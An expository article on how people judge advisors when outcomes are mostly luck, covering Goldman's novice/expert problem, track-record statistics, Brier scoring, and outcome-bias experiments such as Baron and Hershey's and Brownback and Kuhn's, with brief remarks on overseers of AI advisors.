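# How people judge the expertise of advisors when outcomes are mostly luck

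## The problem of judging advisors in noisy domains

People often take advice on subjects they do not understand, so they have to judge the advisor rather than the advice. In most fields, they can judge by results. A mechanic whose repairs hold, for example, is probably a good mechanic. Results help far less in investing, political forecasting and betting, where luck decides so much of each outcome that a good advisor is often wrong and a useless one is often right. Psychologists, philosophers and economists have studied how people choose whom to trust under these conditions, and the same problem now arises with advice from AI systems.

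Suppose an investor is choosing between two advisors. Over the long run, Advisor A's picks beat the market index in 60% of quarters and Advisor B's in 50%, the rate expected from chance. The investor knows neither figure and has seen only one quarter, in which B beat the index and A did not. If the advisors' luck is independent, this happens in 20% of quarters (0.5 × 0.4). A beats the index and B does not in 30%, and in the other 50% both succeed or both fail. So when only one advisor beats the index, an investor who hires that advisor will choose the worse one 40% of the time (0.2 ÷ 0.5).

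A's picks were the better bet in that quarter too, even though they lost. The quality of advice depends on what the advisor could have known at the time and how well the advisor used it. The result also depends on what happened afterwards, which in a single quarter can easily matter more.

A quarter's return is therefore a *noisy outcome*, one that depends so much on chance that it is weak evidence of the quality of the advice. *Skill* is how far an advisor's long-run success rate exceeds what chance or a simple baseline would give, which is ten percentage points for A and zero for B. Nobody can observe skill directly, but an outsider can observe an advisor's *track record*, the list of past predictions and their results.

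Advisors who state probabilities can also be judged on *calibration*, which is how closely those probabilities match actual frequencies. If an advisor is well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The other 30% don't happen, so one failed forecast doesn't show that the advisor is poorly calibrated. A calibrated advisor can still be unhelpful. If half of all funds beat the index, an advisor who gives every fund a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a fund. *Reliance* is how often or how far a person follows an advisor's advice. When the advisor is an AI system, the *overseer* is the person who decides how far to rely on it and is responsible for the result.

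### Why a layperson cannot simply inspect the advice

The investor might try to ignore the quarter's return and judge the two recommendations on their merits. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman explained why this rarely works. In what he calls the novice/2-expert problem, two apparent experts disagree and the novice doesn't have firm enough opinions about the field to decide between them. The novice can check the experts' *exoteric* statements, but much of what each expert says is *esoteric*, meaning the novice can't assess whether it is true. Even a novice who understands every premise is badly placed to tell how strongly the premises support the conclusion, and the rival expert will usually dispute that support.

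Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to judge experts: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who can rate experts (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records. The arguments can help even if the novice can't evaluate them directly. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the novice may take that as some evidence, though not conclusive, that the first has more expertise. Goldman gives much less weight to quickness and smoothness, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can speak that way without having the knowledge.

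Agreement turns out to be worth less than it looks, and Goldman shows why with a short piece of probability. Let H be some claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts each believing it. How far their joint belief should move the novice depends on this ratio:

[P(X | H) × P(Y | X, H)] ÷ [P(X | not-H) × P(Y | X, not-H)]

If Y is just as likely to follow X when H is false as when it is true, the two Y terms cancel, and the novice has only the evidence that X provided. For example, ten newsletters that repeat one bank's forecast provide no more evidence than the forecast itself. This holds even if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

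Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. But a novice who cannot answer questions in the field seems unable to check an expert's past answers. Goldman replies that a statement can be esoteric at one time, meaning that novices cannot judge whether it is true, and exoteric later, when they can. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone on the street there will know. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, the novice can conclude that this person must have some way of knowing that others lack, without learning what it is.

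Market, political and sporting forecasts fit half of this account very well, because anyone can look up the closing price, the election result or the score. They fit the other half poorly, because a correct forecast may be lucky. Goldman emphasises that many of the questions experts answer are not yes/no questions that a lucky guess could settle. A doctor picks among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first aimed a spacecraft at the moon faced indefinitely many possible series of steps. Luck is a poor explanation of success at tasks like these, but it can fully explain a correct answer to a yes/no question such as whether a fund will beat the index. A novice can therefore check whether an advisor's forecasts were right without being able to tell whether the advisor has expertise, at least until there are a great many forecasts to check.

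Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that Goldman's criteria help novices in the cases where they most need help. Levy points out that new brake pads that work are evidence that a mechanic can fit brake pads, but poor evidence that the old ones needed replacing. Advice to insure a portfolio against a crash that never comes raises the same difficulty. Levy also argues that disputes tend not to last where a track record is plain, because people have already used the record to settle them. Noisy domains look like an exception. A fund's returns can be public and undisputed for years without settling whether its manager has any skill, so people keep arguing about it.

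People may also act on records too early. In *Track Records*, Huang built a computer model in which simulated scientists each toss the same biased coin, estimate its bias, and predict the next toss. Every agent can see everyone's full and correctly scored record, and each forms its opinion partly from its own tosses and partly from the opinions of those with the best records. The community ended up less accurate than in a version where agents ranked one another but learned only from their own tosses, and an agent's standing was a much weaker guide to its accuracy. Some agents look good early by luck, and others adopt their views. Once opinions have become similar, it is hard to tell the agents apart even from a long record.

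Making everyone wait for 50 tosses before consulting anyone greatly improved accuracy. The agents are simple, and Huang is cautious about applying the result to real communities. A similar model by Bruner and Holman, in which agents learn more slowly whom to consult, produced a much better outcome. But the first step of the mechanism, early luck attracting followers, requires no unusual conditions and has already happened when the investor hires B after one good quarter.

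### When experience produces real expertise

Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* gives examples of questions that people take to an expert: how to invest retirement savings, why the car is making that noise, whether it will rain on Saturday, why a daughter has a fever. These questions differ a good deal in how well anyone could learn to answer them, though they may all feel like the same kind of request to the person asking.

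The standard account of that difference comes from Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career on the flaws of intuitive judgment, and Klein had studied the impressive intuitions of fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things a person can identify and what happens next. The person must also have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many fires, so both conditions hold and the commander's hunch deserves some trust.

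Individual stocks fail the first condition. Kahneman and Klein argue that if public information could predict how well a stock will do, the price would already reflect it. They call this, to a good approximation, a zero-validity environment, and they put long-term political forecasting in the same class. Their evidence on politics is Philip Tetlock's long study of expert forecasters, who predicted long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. The feedback that finance professionals and intelligence analysts get on their mistaken long-range judgments is also late, infrequent and ambiguous. Experts may still be skilled at short-range political questions, where answers come sooner and fewer events can intervene.

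Kahneman and Klein count poker and bridge as high-validity environments, even though any given hand may go wrong, because the better player reliably finds the more favourable bets. They do not discuss sports betting, which by their criteria seems to fall between high and low validity. The feedback is quick and clear, but the odds, like a share price, already reflect much of what the public knows. A tipster has to beat the odds, and knowing a lot about football may not be enough for that.

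An advisor is harder to judge when they have real knowledge of a closely related subject. A financial analyst may be skilled at judging whether a firm will do well commercially but have no skill in judging whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the rule among professionals. The client can tell that the analyst knows the company but can't easily tell where that knowledge stops. The analyst may not know either, particularly after a few lucky successes.

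Kahneman and Klein's argument is about human intuition and does not carry over directly to machines. An algorithm can do somewhat better than chance by using weak regularities that people fail to detect or cannot apply consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 comparisons, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, in which mechanical prediction beat human judges in about half, roughly tied in most of the rest and lost in eight. The algorithms were still often wrong. Someone supervising such an algorithm may therefore be judging real but slight skill, which is about the hardest kind to recognise from results.

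### What people go by, and how researchers measure it

When people can't easily evaluate the advice and the advisor has little track record, they rely on cues. The most readily available cue is the last result. Judging a decision by its result is called outcome bias when the result adds nothing to what is known about the decision's quality. After a streak of correct calls, people may expect the streak to continue, which is called the hot-hand belief. They also assume that advisors who sound sure are accurate, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. They can mistake fluency, the ease with which they read and understand advice, for a sign that the advisor knows the subject. They may also trust an advisor more for agreeing with them or with other advisors.

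To find out which of these moves people, and by how much, most researchers use some version of the judge-advisor experiment. The participant (the "judge") answers a question, sees an advisor's answer, and may then revise. When the answers are numbers, the usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who first values a share at $100, hears an advisor's estimate of $120 and settles on $108 has a weight of advice of 0.4. Zero means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it outright. Scores outside that range are rare, but they can occur when, for instance, a judge moves away from the advice. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites an early review that put typical values at 0.2 to 0.3 and a recent meta-analysis that put the average at 0.39. Averaging two equally good, independent estimates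 would mean a weight of 0.5, so people on the whole seem to give advice too little weight. But that is an average over many tasks, and it doesn't show whether a particular judge should have listened to a particular advisor.

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) ran a two-choice version that shows how much the design lets an experimenter control. The 46 participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, then said which held more and how sure they were. One of four virtual advisors then agreed or disagreed, sounding sure or unsure, and the participant gave a final answer. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Within each pair, one advisor was always right when it sounded sure, while the other's expressed confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer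 was wrong, and the others got no trial-by-trial feedback. Jaquiery, in *Psychology of advisor choice*, added a stage in which participants who had met two advisors could choose which one to hear from, which is closer to the investor's position.

The group without feedback is the most relevant to noisy domains, and a formula in Pescetelli and Yeung's paper may explain why people can judge advisors without feedback and when they can't. If the judge is right with probability *a* and the advisor, independently, with probability *b*, they will agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). A judge who is right 71% of the time will agree with the 80% advisor on about 63% of trials and with the 60% advisor on about 54%, so agreement carries some information about accuracy. But if *a* is 0.5, the probability of agreement is 0.5 whatever *b* is, so an investor whose own market calls are no better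 than a coin flip will agree equally often with an excellent advisor and a useless one.

Laboratory experiments also make advisors easier to judge than they are in practice. Each of Pescetelli and Yeung's advisors appeared a hundred times, with fixed accuracy, on questions that had a definite answer. An investor who gets quarterly results would need 25 years to see a hundred results from one advisor, and the advisor's methods would be unlikely to stay the same for that long.

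An overseer of an AI advisor is often in the novice's position. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) compares the gap between AI systems and their users in some domains to the gap between experts and laypeople, and notes that non-experts may be unable to follow a system's reasoning even when it is highly reliable. Feedback is also often late or missing. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) gives the example of investment decisions whose outcomes advisors may not see for months or years. The question is whether overseers can use such evidence to tell a skilled system from a lucky one, or whether they rely on the same cues people use with human advisors.

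## How much a track record can show

Investors can learn only a limited amount from a track record, and it is unfair to blame them for not learning more. Probability theory shows what that limit is.

### What one result is worth

Suppose that one advisor in ten is skilled, and that skilled advisors answer 55% of yes/no questions correctly while unskilled ones answer 50% correctly. The share of advisors in a field who are skilled is the *base rate of skill*. Here it is one in ten, so before anyone looks at an advisor's record, the odds that the advisor is skilled are 1 to 9.

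Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, multiplies those odds by the probability of the result if the advisor is skilled, divided by its probability if the advisor is not. This ratio is 0.55 ÷ 0.50 = 1.1 for a hit and 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9 for a miss. Five hits in a row multiply the odds by 1.1 five times, or by 1.61, which raises them from 0.111 to 0.179. The probability that the advisor is skilled is then 0.179 ÷ 1.179, or about 15%, so the advisor is still far more likely to be guessing at random.

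| Record | Odds of skill multiplied by | Probability of skill, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hit | 1.1 | 10.9% |
| 5 hits out of 5 | 1.61 | 15.2% |
| 55 hits out of 100 | 1.65 | 15.5% |
| 60 hits out of 100 | 4.5 | 33.3% |
| 550 hits out of 1,000 | 150 | 94.3% |

A record of 55 hits in 100 and a streak of five hits are almost equally strong evidence of skill, because the 45 misses cancel nearly all of the evidence from the 55 hits. The longer record may still look much more solid. The probability that an advisor is skilled also depends heavily on how common skill is in the field. Five straight hits raise it from 50% to 62% if half the advisors are skilled, but only from 1% to 1.6% if one in a hundred is.

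A five-point difference in success rates is not always hard to detect. Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022) point out in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* that how strongly a success indicates high quality depends on the ratio between the two groups' success rates, not on the gap. In their example, 50% of high-quality people succeed at something and 5% of low-quality people do. If the two groups are equally large, a single success makes high quality 91% likely. Suppose a skilled tipster who backs outsiders picks winners 10% of the time and an unskilled one 5%. The gap is only five points, but each winner doubles the odds that the tipster is skilled. Losing tips must be counted too, and each one lowers those odds by about 5%.

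Multiplying the ratios also assumes that one result doesn't affect the chances of the next. Denrell and colleagues describe two venture capital managers whose early results did affect their later chances. Robin's fund had an early success, became well known, attracted better start-ups and succeeded again. Grace's fund began badly and then did well with a poorer choice of start-ups. In one version of their model, high-quality managers succeed 60% of the time at first and low-quality ones 40%. After an early success the rates are 70% and 59.5%, so a second success adds little evidence. After an early failure they are 50% and 5%, so low-quality managers rarely recover. A manager who succeeded twice therefore has a 64% probability of being high-quality, compared with 87% for one who failed and then succeeded. An analyst whose early luck brought a bigger research team might be in Robin's position.

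### How many predictions it takes

Statisticians often calculate how long a record has to be for a test to distinguish skill from luck. By one common convention, a coin-flipper should have only a 5% chance of appearing better or worse than chance, and a skilled advisor should have an 80% chance of passing the test (its "power").

Over *n* predictions, a coin-flipper's hit rate varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5 ÷ √n. To keep false alarms to 5%, the pass mark must be 1.96 standard deviations above 50%, which is 0.5 + 0.980 ÷ √n. The skilled advisor's hit rate varies around 55%, with a standard deviation of 0.497 ÷ √n. For that advisor to pass 80% of the time, the pass mark must be 0.84 standard deviations below 55%, which is 0.55 − 0.419 ÷ √n. Both conditions hold when

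0.05 = (0.980 + 0.419) ÷ √n

which gives an *n* of about 783. The pass mark is then 419 hits. An advisor who makes one prediction a week needs 15 years to get there, and one who makes one a quarter needs 196. The required number falls roughly with the square of the edge, so Advisor A from the opening example, who beats the index in 60% of quarters, needs only 194 of them. That is still more than 48 years. An advisor who is right 52% of the time needs about 4,900 predictions.

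The chance that an advisor who passes the test is skilled still depends on the base rate of skill. If 100 of 1,000 advisors are skilled, about 80 of them will pass, along with 22 or 23 of the 900 unskilled advisors, who pass by luck. An advisor who passes then has a 78% chance of being skilled. If only 10 of the 1,000 are skilled, the chance is about 24%.

The predictions must also be independent. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this among the main qualities of a good question set, because correlated outcomes weaken the statistical evidence and let forecasters gain too much from a single piece of luck. Someone who recommends ten technology shares in the same quarter has made closer to one prediction than ten. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.5, the ten results carry about as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

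Investors can judge a fund by how much it beats its benchmark, as well as how often. The usual measure is the *information ratio*, a fund's average yearly return above its benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A manager who beats the benchmark by an average of 1.5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 5 points, has an information ratio of 0.3. After *T* years, the standard error of the average is 5 ÷ √T, so the t-statistic (the average divided by its standard error) is about 0.3 × √T. It reaches 2, the usual rough threshold for statistical significance, after about 44 years.

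A manager with exactly this much skill has only about an even chance of reaching the threshold within 44 years, because luck is as likely to push the measured average down as up. An 80% chance takes about 87 years. Using monthly returns doesn't help, because they are noisier relative to their average, which cancels the benefit of having more of them. Counting winning quarters takes even longer, because it ignores how large each win or loss was. If returns follow a bell curve, this manager beats the index in about 56% of quarters, and a test based only on wins and losses would take about 137 years.

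### Choosing the best record out of many

Investors often notice an advisor because of a good record. They rarely pick an advisor at random and then look up the record.

If 1,000 people each call five coin flips, about 31 of them will get all five right (1,000 ÷ 32). In a field of 1,000 advisors, 100 of them skilled, about 28 unskilled advisors and 5 skilled ones will get all five right. So about 15% of the advisors with perfect streaks are skilled (5 of 33), the same answer as before. An investor who picks an advisor for a streak can therefore still judge the streak correctly, as long as they can see the whole field and keep in mind what share of advisors are skilled.

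A track record can mislead when the advisor chooses who sees it. In the split-prediction scam, a swindler tells 500 people that a share will rise and another 500 that it will fall. The swindler then drops the half who received the wrong prediction and splits the rest again. After five rounds, about 31 people have received five correct predictions in a row. Each of the original 1,000 people had a 1 in 32 chance of this whether or not the swindler knew anything about shares, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is exactly 1 and the streak is no evidence of expertise.

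In *When Transparency Fails*, Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024) used the same mechanism in a laboratory in Singapore. They gave each of 750 students five sealed envelopes, each with a prediction for one coin flip. The students supplied nearly all the coins and took turns flipping them. For each flip, the experimenters put "heads" in about half the envelopes and "tails" in the rest. The first prediction was right for 363 students, the first two for 178, the first three for 85 and the first four for 44. In an earlier version of the experiment, many participants paid for further predictions after a short streak.

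A business can produce an impressive track record through luck, without lying to anyone. If a firm runs 32 funds and each has an even chance of beating the index in any year, there is a 64% chance that at least one will beat it five years running, provided the funds' luck is independent, and the firm can then advertise that fund.

In 2012, Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed that extreme performers may be less skilled, on average, than those just below them. When early success makes later success more likely, the effects of luck grow, so an extreme result suggests an unusually large amount of luck. The same pattern can also arise among fund managers who take different levels of risk. Suppose there are equal numbers of two kinds of manager. Steady managers beat the index by 1 point a year on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, while gamblers trail it by 1 point on average, with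 a standard deviation of 20. About three in four managers who beat the index by 5 points in a given year are steady, but about nine in ten of those who beat it by 15 points are gamblers.

A very high performance can be weaker evidence of skill than a moderately high one, even when weaker performers don't take more risks. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms whose performance was the sum of skill (1 or 0, equally likely) and luck. Each firm drew its luck once and kept it for life. In every period the worst 10% dropped out and new firms replaced them. When luck followed a bell curve, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When it followed a distribution with a long tail, in which extreme values are much more common, the share rose at first and then fell back towards half. Firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than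 firms that had survived 20. With that distribution, a firm with a performance of 1.6 has a 72% chance of being highly skilled, while a firm with a performance of 10 has only a 55% chance, because a performance that high is almost always due to luck.

The effect vanished when the firms drew new luck in every period. An advisor's separate yes/no calls are more like that case, so each additional correct call still makes the record slightly better evidence of skill. The danger is greater with totals that carry early luck forward, such as the return since launch of a fund that made one enormous gain in its first year.

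### When skill changes

All these calculations treat skill as fixed, but it can change. A fund may lose its best analyst, or a method may stop working once others copy it. Recent results are then better evidence of current skill than old ones, so someone who gives them more weight may be reasoning well. If the change is abrupt, as when a provider replaces the model behind an AI advisor, the older results may in effect be those of a different advisor.

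For gradual change, a common method is to multiply the weight of each result by a constant factor for every newer one. With a factor of 0.9, the latest result has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and the tenth before the latest about 0.35. However long the record is, the weights never add up to more than 10. The effective number of results is the square of this sum divided by the sum of the squared weights, and it can't exceed

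10² ÷ 5.26 = 19

A hit rate based on nineteen results has a standard error of about 11.5 percentage points, more than twice the five-point edge the investor is trying to detect. A longer track record doesn't help, because the method discounts old results as fast as it adds new ones.

Such heavy discounting is right only if skill changes very fast. If an advisor's true hit rate drifts at random after every prediction, the best factor is 0.9 when the typical step is about five percentage points, which is the difference between a skilled advisor and an unskilled one. When the typical step is one point, which is still fast, the best factor is about 0.98, and the record can provide at most 99 results' worth of evidence. To keep the 783 results' worth that the test requires, the factor has to be about 0.997, which means a result loses half its weight after about 270 newer ones. When results are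 noisier, it takes longer to learn that skill has changed, and a few recent results should count for less.

### Why scored probabilities are better evidence

Advisors who state probabilities give an investor more to go on than those who only say yes or no. The usual way to score them is the *Brier score*, the average of

(p − x)²

over all the questions, where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a proposed benchmark for AI forecasters, give the example of an event that a prediction market prices at 60% and a forecaster puts at 80%. If it happens, the market scores 0.16 and the forecaster 0.04. If it doesn't, they score 0.36 and 0.64, so the forecaster pays heavily for the extra confidence.

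If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster can't change the first term and minimises the second by setting *p* equal to *q*, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score. For an event with a true probability of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while one who says 100% has an expected score of 0.30.

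Suppose two advisors forecast the same 100 events, half with a 90% chance of happening and half with a 60% chance. The first advisor can tell which are which and says 90% or 60%, while the second can't and says 75% every time. Both are perfectly calibrated. Both also think every event more likely than not, so they get exactly the same number right, about 75, and would still tie however many questions they answered. But the first has an expected Brier score of 0.165 and the second 0.1875, and about 230 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Calibeating* (2022) describes an extreme case in which two forecasters are equally well calibrated but one scores 0 and the other 0.25.

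Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls counting correct yes/no answers "an extremely inefficient procedure" for comparing forecasters. But scoring their probabilities is more informative only when those probabilities vary. If an advisor gives every prediction the same 55% probability, the investor learns no more from scoring the probabilities than from counting hits and misses.

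Even when forecasts are given as probabilities, luck takes a long time to average out. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) imagines a "savant" who knows the true probability of every event and a rival who is always ten points off. If the true probabilities are 50%, the rival's errors worsen the rival's score by only 0.01 per question on average, while luck typically moves it by about 0.1 on a single question. The rival will still be ahead of the savant about one time in six after 100 questions, and about one time in fifty after 400. Assuming that a forecaster typically differs from the market by 15 points, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that one whose Brier score is really 0.02 better than the market's needs about 350 resolved predictions for an 80% chance of showing that edge. An edge of 0.01 takes about 1,400.

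MacKay suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the winner of a prediction tournament is almost certainly the best forecaster if the winning margin is above 0.02. MacKay won the York mathematics department's tournament for the 2010 football World Cup by only 0.002, over a head of department who had copied the bookmakers' odds. A prize for first place makes the ranking even less reliable, because players who are slightly behind near the end have a reason to exaggerate their probabilities in the hope of getting lucky.

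With more contestants, the winner can be a surprisingly poor guide to who is best. Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 forecasters and 100 questions, in which the typical error in the forecasters' probabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points. In a contest between two forecasters, one with a typical error of 10 points would beat one with a typical error of 15 about 78% of the time. Yet the tournament winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate of the 300. The most accurate forecasters never won, because they gave nearly the same probabilities and so got nearly the same score. The less accurate forecasters' scores fell above and below that score, and a few were lucky enough to err in the right direction on most questions.

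That result depends on some forecasters being almost perfect. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, with typical errors from 15 to 45 points, the better forecasters won more often, though less often than one might expect. The model also assumes that forecasters make independent errors, but real forecasters see much of the same evidence and often err together. Aldous quotes research on real tournaments that found that forecasters chosen for their results in one year stayed highly accurate for the next two, which is much better evidence of skill than a single win.

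### Easy and hard questions

A Brier score depends on the questions as well as the forecaster. As MacKay explains, someone who knows only how often it rains, and gives that figure every day, will score 0.25 where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten. The second score looks far better but takes no more skill. Dividing each score by the local baseline doesn't fix this, because it also changes how much a given amount of skill affects the result. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from different sets of events.

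Averaging scores over a mixture of questions can also hide the more impressive skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 even-chance questions and 50 about rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no special knowledge of the other questions scores about 0.125, where lower is better. Another has no insight into the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-chance questions, and gets a better overall score of about 0.1. An investor who wants warning of a crash might well prefer the first forecaster.

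Advisors who choose their own questions can improve their scores by choosing easy ones, as *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) notes of users on a public forecasting site. Scores can vary much more between questions than between forecasters. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), a comparison of seven AI models, the question accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores and the model for 0.5%. Seven models are too few to estimate the second figure precisely, but a raw average could easily reflect the questions more than the model.

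The usual remedy is to compare forecasters on the same questions. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* rescales each score by the average and spread of everyone's scores on that question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which subtracts an estimate of how hard each question was for all the methods tested on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov subtract the forecaster's score from the market price's score at the deadline, so a forecaster who copies the market gets zero. An investor can do the same with a tipster who states probabilities, by scoring the probabilities implied by the bookmaker's odds on the same matches. But predictions about private companies or distant political events may have no market price or rival forecasts to compare against, which makes it hard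 to tell a good forecaster from someone who picked easy questions.

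## Experiments on judging decisions by their results

It is hard to tell whether real investors overreact to a single result, because how much they should change their opinion depends partly on what the advisor might have known. Psychologists avoided this problem by designing experiments in which the result should not change anyone's opinion. They told participants everything the decision-maker knew and then how the decision turned out, so any effect of the result on participants' judgments was outcome bias.

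### Surgery, roulette and decks of cards

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician went ahead. In one version of the case the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, the average gap was 0.70.

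Each student saw both versions, far apart in the list, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. The two ratings were equal in 46% of pairs, which suggests that people might judge more fairly when they compare decisions side by side. When the ratings differed, the successful version got the higher rating almost five times as often as the unsuccessful one. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still rated successes higher. Four of the eight said they had ignored the results, but all four showed the bias.

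Some students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the case said. So Baron and Hershey also used gambles, and told 40 participants that a fair roulette wheel decided every result. In one gamble, a man turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated this choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the sure $200 instead, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. An advisor who tells a client not to buy a share may likewise lose credit if the share goes up, even if the advice was sound.

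In a later set of medical cases, the physician who made the decision never performed the operation and knew nothing that the participants didn't. Of 33 participants, 29 said that the result should not count in judging the decision. Those 29 still rated decisions higher when they turned out well, but only by 2.9 points on the 60-point scale. Participants also predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. Among the 25 who said that results should not count in this prediction either, a good result still raised the prediction by 3.4 points. One person who thought results should count explained that a good result shows the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

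The last of these experiments is the most like choosing an advisor. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate would pick a deck of cards for both of them. Each would get $20 if the card drawn was red and nothing if it was black. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other had an unknown mix. The classmate tried one deck and then the other, and either won both times or lost both times. The students then said at what price they would let the classmate make the next two choices. After two wins, 18 students were more willing than before and 1 was less willing. After two losses, 5 were more willing and 20 were less willing. Still, 88 of the 111 called the classmate an average decision-maker.

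When the classmate started with the unknown deck, the students had a reason to trust a loser over a winner. A winning red card from that deck suggests that it holds more reds, so a winner should stay with it and a loser should switch. The classmate always switched, so the loser made the better second choice. The students still became more willing to trust the winner and less willing to trust the loser.

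Baron and Hershey's main explanation is that people apply a useful rule too broadly. Bad results often come from bad decisions, so people treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision even when they already know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey also tested whether a result draws attention to the arguments it supports, as when a death makes the risk of surgery seem more important. This explained at most part of the bias.

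### A larger replication

Twenty students are too few for a precise estimate. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. On the same scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Cohen's *d*, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings, was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. Psychologists conventionally call values above 0.8 large.

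The bigger gap for the physician may mean that some participants still suspected that a doctor would know more about this patient than the 8% figure. The replication used only one case. No one rated the decision without being told a result, so the replication can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

Most of Baron and Hershey's students said that results should not count, but only 44 of the 705 people who finished the replication's online survey took that view. The average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant that results should definitely count. Some people may have taken "the outcome" to mean the risks and benefits known in advance, which should count. Those 44 people still rated decisions higher when they turned out well (*d* = 0.64), although with so few people the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. Baron and Hershey described people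 who broke a rule they accepted, but many people may not accept the rule and may think that a result is a fair test of a decision.

### Punishing bad luck

Participants in these studies had to trust the experimenters' account of what the decision-maker knew, and their answers had no financial consequences for them. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, dealt with both problems. They paired students as "principals" and "agents" for 13 rounds, with a new partner each round. A principal won $6 if a six-sided die landed on one of their winning numbers. Every principal started with one winning number, and the agent could buy them up to four more at 50 cents each. After seeing how many numbers the agent had bought and how the die had landed, the principal could take up to $4 from the agent, paying 25 cents for each dollar taken.

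The agent controls only the number of purchases, which the principal sees. If the agent buys two, the principal has three winning numbers and a 50% chance of winning, whether the agent is usually generous or buys nothing. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore 1, and the roll adds no information about the agent. The principal can't defend judging the agent by results in the way that a client who can't see an advisor's work reasonably can.

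Principals punished bad luck anyway. Among agents who had bought equally many numbers, they took $0.67 less from those who won than from those who lost. Each extra number an agent bought reduced the punishment by $0.36, so winning helped an agent almost as much as buying two extra numbers. Another group of principals had to choose the punishment before they learned how the die had landed, and for them each extra number reduced it by $0.57. This suggests seeing the result distracts people from effort, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

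Misdirected punishment also did some harm. Agents who had bought fewer than four numbers tended to buy more after a principal punished them, but agents who had bought all four tended to buy fewer.

### Attempts to remove the bias

Brownback and Kuhn next let principals choose whether to see the roll before they decided on a punishment. Principals who thought the roll might sway them could wait, because everyone learned the result at the end of the round. About 90% looked when it was free, and 30% looked even when it cost 25 cents. Principals with this choice also responded less to effort than either of the other groups, taking only $0.07 less for each extra number. The remedy relies on people expecting to be biased, and few seem to have expected it. Only 32% of principals said they had avoided looking so as not to punish an agent who didn't deserve it.

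Having outsiders decide the punishment didn't remove the effect of luck either. Brownback and Kuhn recruited 99 people online who had no stake in the roll but could spend their own money to punish agents. These outsiders took $0.28 less from agents after a win, and $0.20 less for each extra number the agent bought. Disappointment at losing $6 can't explain the effect of a win, because the outsiders had lost nothing.

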